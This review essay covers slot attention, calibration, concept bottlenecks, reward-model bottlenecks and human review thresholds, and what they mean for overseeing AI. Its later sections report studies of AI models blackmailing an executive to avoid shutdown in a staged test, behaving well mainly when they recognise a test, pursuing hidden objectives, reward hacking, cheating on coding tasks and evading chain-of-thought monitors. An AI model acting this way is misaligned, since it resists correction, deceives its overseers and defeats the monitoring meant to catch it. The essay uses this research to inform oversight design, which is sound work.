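Slots can help a network notice that an image is unfamiliar. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, built a detector that works in four steps:

1. Slot attention divides an image's features among several slots.
2. A classifier names the most likely class for each slot, such as "dog" for two slots and "cat" for a third.
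3. The system records every such combination of classes that occurs in the training images.
4. For a new image, it checks whether all the slots agree, whether they form a recorded combination, or whether the combination is new. It uses a different familiarity score in each case.

In one analysis, 54.9% of familiar test images had a recorded combination, while 67.9% of images from a very different dataset had a new one. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the method's AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images was 2.13 points higher than a leading rival's on one image model and 0.71 points higher on another. The difference grew to about 3.5 points when the familiar images also included drawings and corrupted photographs of known classes.

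This AUROC compares familiar images with unfamiliar ones, whereas type-2 AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones. Neither requires the scores to be accurate probabilities. If the slots form a recorded combination, with a confidence of 0.8 in "dog" and 0.5 in "cat", the familiarity score is

$$1-(1-0.8)(1-0.5)=0.9$$

The score is higher than either confidence. That is reasonable if the score measures evidence that the image contains something familiar, but it doesn't mean that "dog" has a 90% chance of being the right label.

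Dai and colleagues also report that slots lower the network's confidence from 52.9% to 20.8% on a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea. They describe this as reducing overconfidence. To know whether 20.8% is better calibrated, they would need to check how often the predicted label is right across many such pictures.

The information bottleneck shows the difference more clearly. Fischer's strongly compressed VIB model was close to well calibrated, but its rate separated clothing from random noise with an AUROC of only 0.57. A much more weakly compressed model scored 1.00, even though weak compression left models nearly as overconfident as ordinary ones. In Alemi and colleagues' tests, a temperature of 100 raised the ordinary network's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.89 for telling clothing from handwritten digits, but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.75 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

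### The missing measurement

No published study appears to report expected calibration error (ECE) for slot attention, a shared workspace or a Perceiver-style network, which condenses its input into a small set of vectors. The closest work is *Repulsive Attention* (2020), which trains a transformer's attention heads to differ from one another and reports a much lower ECE than standard attention. The result suggests that variety among the parts of one network can help calibration, as it does in an ensemble, but the design has neither slots nor a shared memory.

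An experiment could fill the gap with frozen DINOv2 features and four classifiers of similar size:

- one that reads all the patch vectors
- one that reads seven vectors from ordinary attention, without competition
- one that reads seven slots, with the same amount of pretraining as the seven ordinary vectors
- one whose modules exchange information through a shared workspace with seven places

The experimenters would train each design several times and compare versions with similar accuracy. They would measure ECE and type-2 AUROC on familiar photographs, corrupted ones and new ones from other sources, before and after fitting a temperature on familiar data. They would also test an ensemble of ordinary classifiers with the same total computation, to see whether the workspace is a better use of that computation.

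If a workspace lowered ECE only before temperature scaling, it would have changed only the overall level of confidence. A higher AUROC at equal accuracy would mean that the workspace made the network's confidence better at separating correct predictions from errors. If ECE also stayed lower on shifted photographs after scaling, the workspace would improve calibration in a way that temperature scaling does not. Repeating the comparison with three and fifteen slots would show whether the benefit came from the narrow channel, and adding VIB's noise and penalty to the slots would test compression separately.

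Testing existing slot models first would take less compute because it requires no new training. Standard slot attention starts from random values, so the same image can produce slightly different slots each time. Researchers could run a trained model ten times per image and average its probabilities to see whether this noise improves calibration.

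## What this means for AI systems that people must oversee

Well-calibrated confidence would help supervisors decide which answers to check, but they also need to see what a system is about to do and why. The experiments with slots and small workspace agents can't establish how to build a large language model that people can supervise, because they used much smaller networks on other tasks. They can inform narrower choices about whether to give people an internal channel to read, whether to put a bottleneck in the model that scores another model during training, and which confidence signal should determine when a decision goes to a person.

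### Reading the J-space in an audit

The J-space, the set of word-linked patterns that Claude uses in silent reasoning, is the best-studied internal channel of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues used a lens to read it while Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant in a staged scenario. The assistant learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

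They then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of that last kind and ran the scenario 180 times with and without the change. With the change, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, although the model still refused in 93% of runs with the change.

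In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls this result confounded. Removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and the words it writes affect what it does next. A fairer control would ban those words from the output without changing the J-space, then count the blackmail attempts again.

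Two other tests used models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had a hidden aim of satisfying the biases of the reward models used in training. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among its top 25 lens words even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The other had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the lens showed "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests. Later safety training made its chat answers look harmless but only weakened this signal in the lens, and the model still misbehaved on longer coding tasks.

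False alarms are a bigger problem than these examples suggest. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple J-space score for whether a model suspects it is being tested. They compared it with another interpretability tool, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. The score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85% of the time. With a score this accurate, a threshold that catches 77% of the flagged positions (about 150) would also catch roughly 23% of the rest (more than 21,000). An investigator could use the score to decide where to look, but not as proof.

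Nanda similarly expects the lens to be good for generating hypotheses but weaker for checking them. His team reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because they made errors or the model is less capable. A forum post, *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, reports that the lens did worse than a simpler method in all 11 layers of GPT-2, a small, old model. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, so even in Claude, a reading that shows nothing wrong doesn't rule out misbehaviour.

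### Training a model on what it would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, had the model start on them and cut each attempt off at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
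3. The model wrote an answer with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in view, and the researchers then deleted the principles.
4. They trained the model on these answers only, and not on its behaviour in the tasks.

In the tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test put it in a transcript where an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report. The other gave it a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead the user. The scores run from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive):

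| Test | Before training | After training | After training, implanted words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Misleading role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The last column shows the results after the researchers removed ethics-related directions that training had strengthened, such as "honestly" and "transparent". On the invented bug, removing them undid nearly all the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model. On the misleading role, removing them also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the rise there is not due to the training.

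Using the J-space for training, as this method does, may make it less useful for auditing, because once a developer has trained a model so that "honest" appears there, the word is weaker evidence of honesty. The removal test suggests that the words still affected Haiku 4.5's behaviour. More training of this kind could weaken that link, so a developer who uses the lens for both training and auditing would need to keep repeating the test.

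### Layers made of named concepts

Concept bottleneck models build the readable channel in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. The first turns a picture $x$ into scores for concepts that people have named, and the second sees only those scores:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

A bird classifier with a concept bottleneck first estimates features such as wing colour and beak shape, then uses them to name the species. If a person sees that the estimated wing colour is wrong, they can correct it, and the classifier updates its prediction.

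Koh and colleagues also tested the design under shift by placing each bird species on its own type of background in training, then changing the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misclassified about 63% of the birds, and the concept models misclassified about half. On familiar pictures, the concept models' error rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. The improvement under shift is large, but the concept models had also learned from labels for every attribute. To isolate the effect of the bottleneck, they would need to be compared with an ordinary network trained on the same attribute labels without having to route its answer through them.

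Concept scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe. If the score for "red breast" is 0.61 for one species and 0.64 for another, a person reads both as "probably red", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports this leakage even with concepts that had little to do with the task. Scores for whether a digit was a 4 or a 5 helped a network tell odd digits from even ones better than those two facts should allow.

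Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents most of this leakage, since 20 concepts can then carry at most 20 bits. It also removes real uncertainty, such as when a photo doesn't show a bird's breast clearly. Someone also has to choose the concepts in advance, and listing everything that might matter in a long software task is harder than listing the features that distinguish bird species.

### Written reasoning

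Today's language models already have a readable bottleneck in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that information inside a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model has to write down a late result and read it back to process it through all the layers again. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text.

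In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on the steps they write. The models tracked four letters through a series of swaps between boxes and wrote down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the final answer followed the change. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the change 16–18% of the time for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% of the time for the model with 14 billion. Small models make more mistakes of their own, but the trend remained when Xin counted only problems where the model's steps had been correct up to that point.

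This result applies when a task requires written steps. Without them, every capable model was at chance on four or more swaps, but success on two swaps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. So as models grow, they follow their written steps more closely on tasks that require them, but they can also do more tasks without them.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reading their reasoning worked far better than reading only their actions and outputs. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve what models can do without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models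 better at controlling what their reasoning looks like. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable, though they call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies.

Some released models are already harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for Astra, an OpenAI model whose reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. A design change that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out therefore makes the model harder to supervise, and accuracy tests won't reveal this.

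### Bottlenecks in reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. If the reward model gives answers higher scores for an irrelevant feature, such as length, training will reinforce that feature. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

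*InfoRM* (2024) adds an information bottleneck to the reward model. An encoder turns each answer into a noisy code, and a small network computes the reward from the code alone. For a preferred answer with code $s_w$ and a rejected one with code $s_l$, training maximises the average of

$$\log\sigma\bigl(r(s_w)-r(s_l)\bigr)-\beta\,(K_w+K_l)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into a probability that people prefer the first answer. $K_w$ and $K_l$ measure how much information each code carries about its answer, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty on that information, as in the bottleneck for classifiers. Keeping a detail that doesn't help predict the preference only adds to the penalty, so training should remove it.

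To measure over-optimisation, the researchers used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Training against InfoRM consistently avoided the decline in gold scores, with and without errors in the preference labels. The bottleneck improved results more than a larger reward model did. It also resisted hacking better than the usual remedy, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. This penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting behaviour, and the researchers tested several strengths of it with 25% label noise. These comparisons make it unlikely that InfoRM's gains come from extra size or from merely limiting how far the trained model changes.

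The 2025 successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses the same codes to detect hacking. It measures how far an answer's code $s$ lies from those of the model before reinforcement learning, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

For one-dimensional data, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked were much further from the mean than normal ones and formed a separate group. A developer could monitor the distance during training to detect hacking.

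The weakness is that the bottleneck treats a feature as irrelevant only if it doesn't predict the labels. If the judges who compared the answers tended to prefer longer ones regardless of content, length predicts the labels and the bottleneck will keep it. The method should therefore help much more with random errors and accidental patterns than with a bias that the judges share. It may also discard information that matters only rarely. If a dangerous instruction appears in one comparison in 10,000, encoding it improves the training objective very little.

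### Deciding when to ask a person

Suppose a human review has a loss of 1, an undetected mistake has a loss of 20, and the reviewer catches every mistake. If the system is right with probability $p$, acting alone has an expected loss of $20(1-p)$, so the system should ask a person whenever $p$ is below 0.95.

This rule works only if the confidence is accurate near the threshold on the data the system receives in use. If answers with a stated confidence above 0.95 are right only 85% of the time after the data shifts, the average loss from acting on one is 3 units, three times the loss from a review. This can happen even when the expected calibration error (ECE) is low. If 5% of answers have confidence above 0.95, a ten-point gap between their confidence and accuracy adds only 0.005 to the ECE. A developer should report accuracy above the threshold on several kinds of shifted data.

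When reviewers' time is limited, ranking answers by confidence matters more. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer can check only the 200 least confident, the reviewer will find about 20 mistakes when the type-2 AUROC is 0.5 and all 100 when the ranking is perfect.

No one has published calibration errors for shared workspaces, so there is no evidence yet for choosing one over an ensemble or temperature scaling to improve calibration. A system could also use the slot-based detector that Dai and colleagues built to send any image with a new combination of objects to a person, however confident the classifier is.

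*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the probability of harm is too high. The proposal doesn't depend on a workspace, despite Yoshua Bengio's earlier work on the consciousness prior.

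The caution comes from averaging over theories instead of trusting the best one. Suppose that one theory has a probability of 0.9 and puts the risk of harm at 1%, while another has a probability of 0.1 and puts it at 60%. The combined risk is

$$0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.60=0.069$$

A guardrail with a limit of 5% would block the action, but one that used only the more likely theory would allow it. The network is supposed to learn the probabilities from a training objective that rewards it for matching the correct weighting of theories. The safety argument requires the trained network to come close to that weighting on unfamiliar questions, which is the same calibration problem. It doesn't require a workspace, though a designer could build either part with one. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and doesn't test a finished system.

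### What a readable channel can cost

A channel that carries less information can lose something a supervisor needs, as the concept models' extra errors on familiar birds illustrate. A person who supervises through a shared channel can also be misled by the same errors as the modules. If the workspace wrongly contains "the customer approved this", the modules will act on it, and a person who checks only the workspace will see nothing wrong. Supervisors therefore need evidence from outside the channel, such as the customer's message.

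Training may also make the channel uninformative, even if nobody trains it directly. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three language models with rewards that conflicted with their instructions, such as a reward for exceeding the word limit in the prompt. The rewards depended only on the final outputs. By the end of training, the models exploited the flaw in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times as much.

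The monitor saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer, and a simple word count would have caught this failure. This is a good reason to check outputs as well as reasoning. Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that makes the exploitation easier to see but doesn't stop it. They had a language model infer from high- and low-scoring outputs what the reward really favoured, then put that description in the prompt during training. Detection scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

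Direct pressure on written reasoning is riskier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train this reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on it. Bakker and Anwar (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that some pressure can help. They reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that earlier training had taught to evade a monitor. In principle, reasoning written in a private code could also be highly informative about the output, so developers using this method would still have to check that people can read the reasoning.

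### Choices a designer can make now

The evidence is strong enough to justify several choices:

- Keep written reasoning, measure how informative it is after each major change in training, and monitor actions and outputs as well.
- Use internal readings such as the J-lens to find leads in an audit, but confirm them by other means.
- Try an information bottleneck in a reward model when the preference labels are noisy, and test separately for biases that the judges share.
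- Set the threshold for human review using shifted data, with an ensemble if the computation is affordable.

None of these requires a shared workspace. The idea that building one into a language model would make it easier to supervise still rests mainly on an analogy with people, who can report what is in their brain's workspace. A narrow channel isn't necessarily readable. The workspace in Phua's agent holds just 64 numbers, none of which has a name. Even a readable message may reveal little about what happens next. For example, the broadcast names in He and Wu's networks were only pointers, so a person reading one wouldn't know which facts the receiving module retrieved.

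Built-in workspaces may have one advantage over the J-space, because a designer can make them the only route between modules, which prevents a practised habit in one module from reaching the others unseen. To test whether that helps, researchers could train two language models of equal size and ability, one with a workspace that its modules can't bypass and one without, and plant the same hidden objective in both. Separate teams of auditors would then have equal time to find it.
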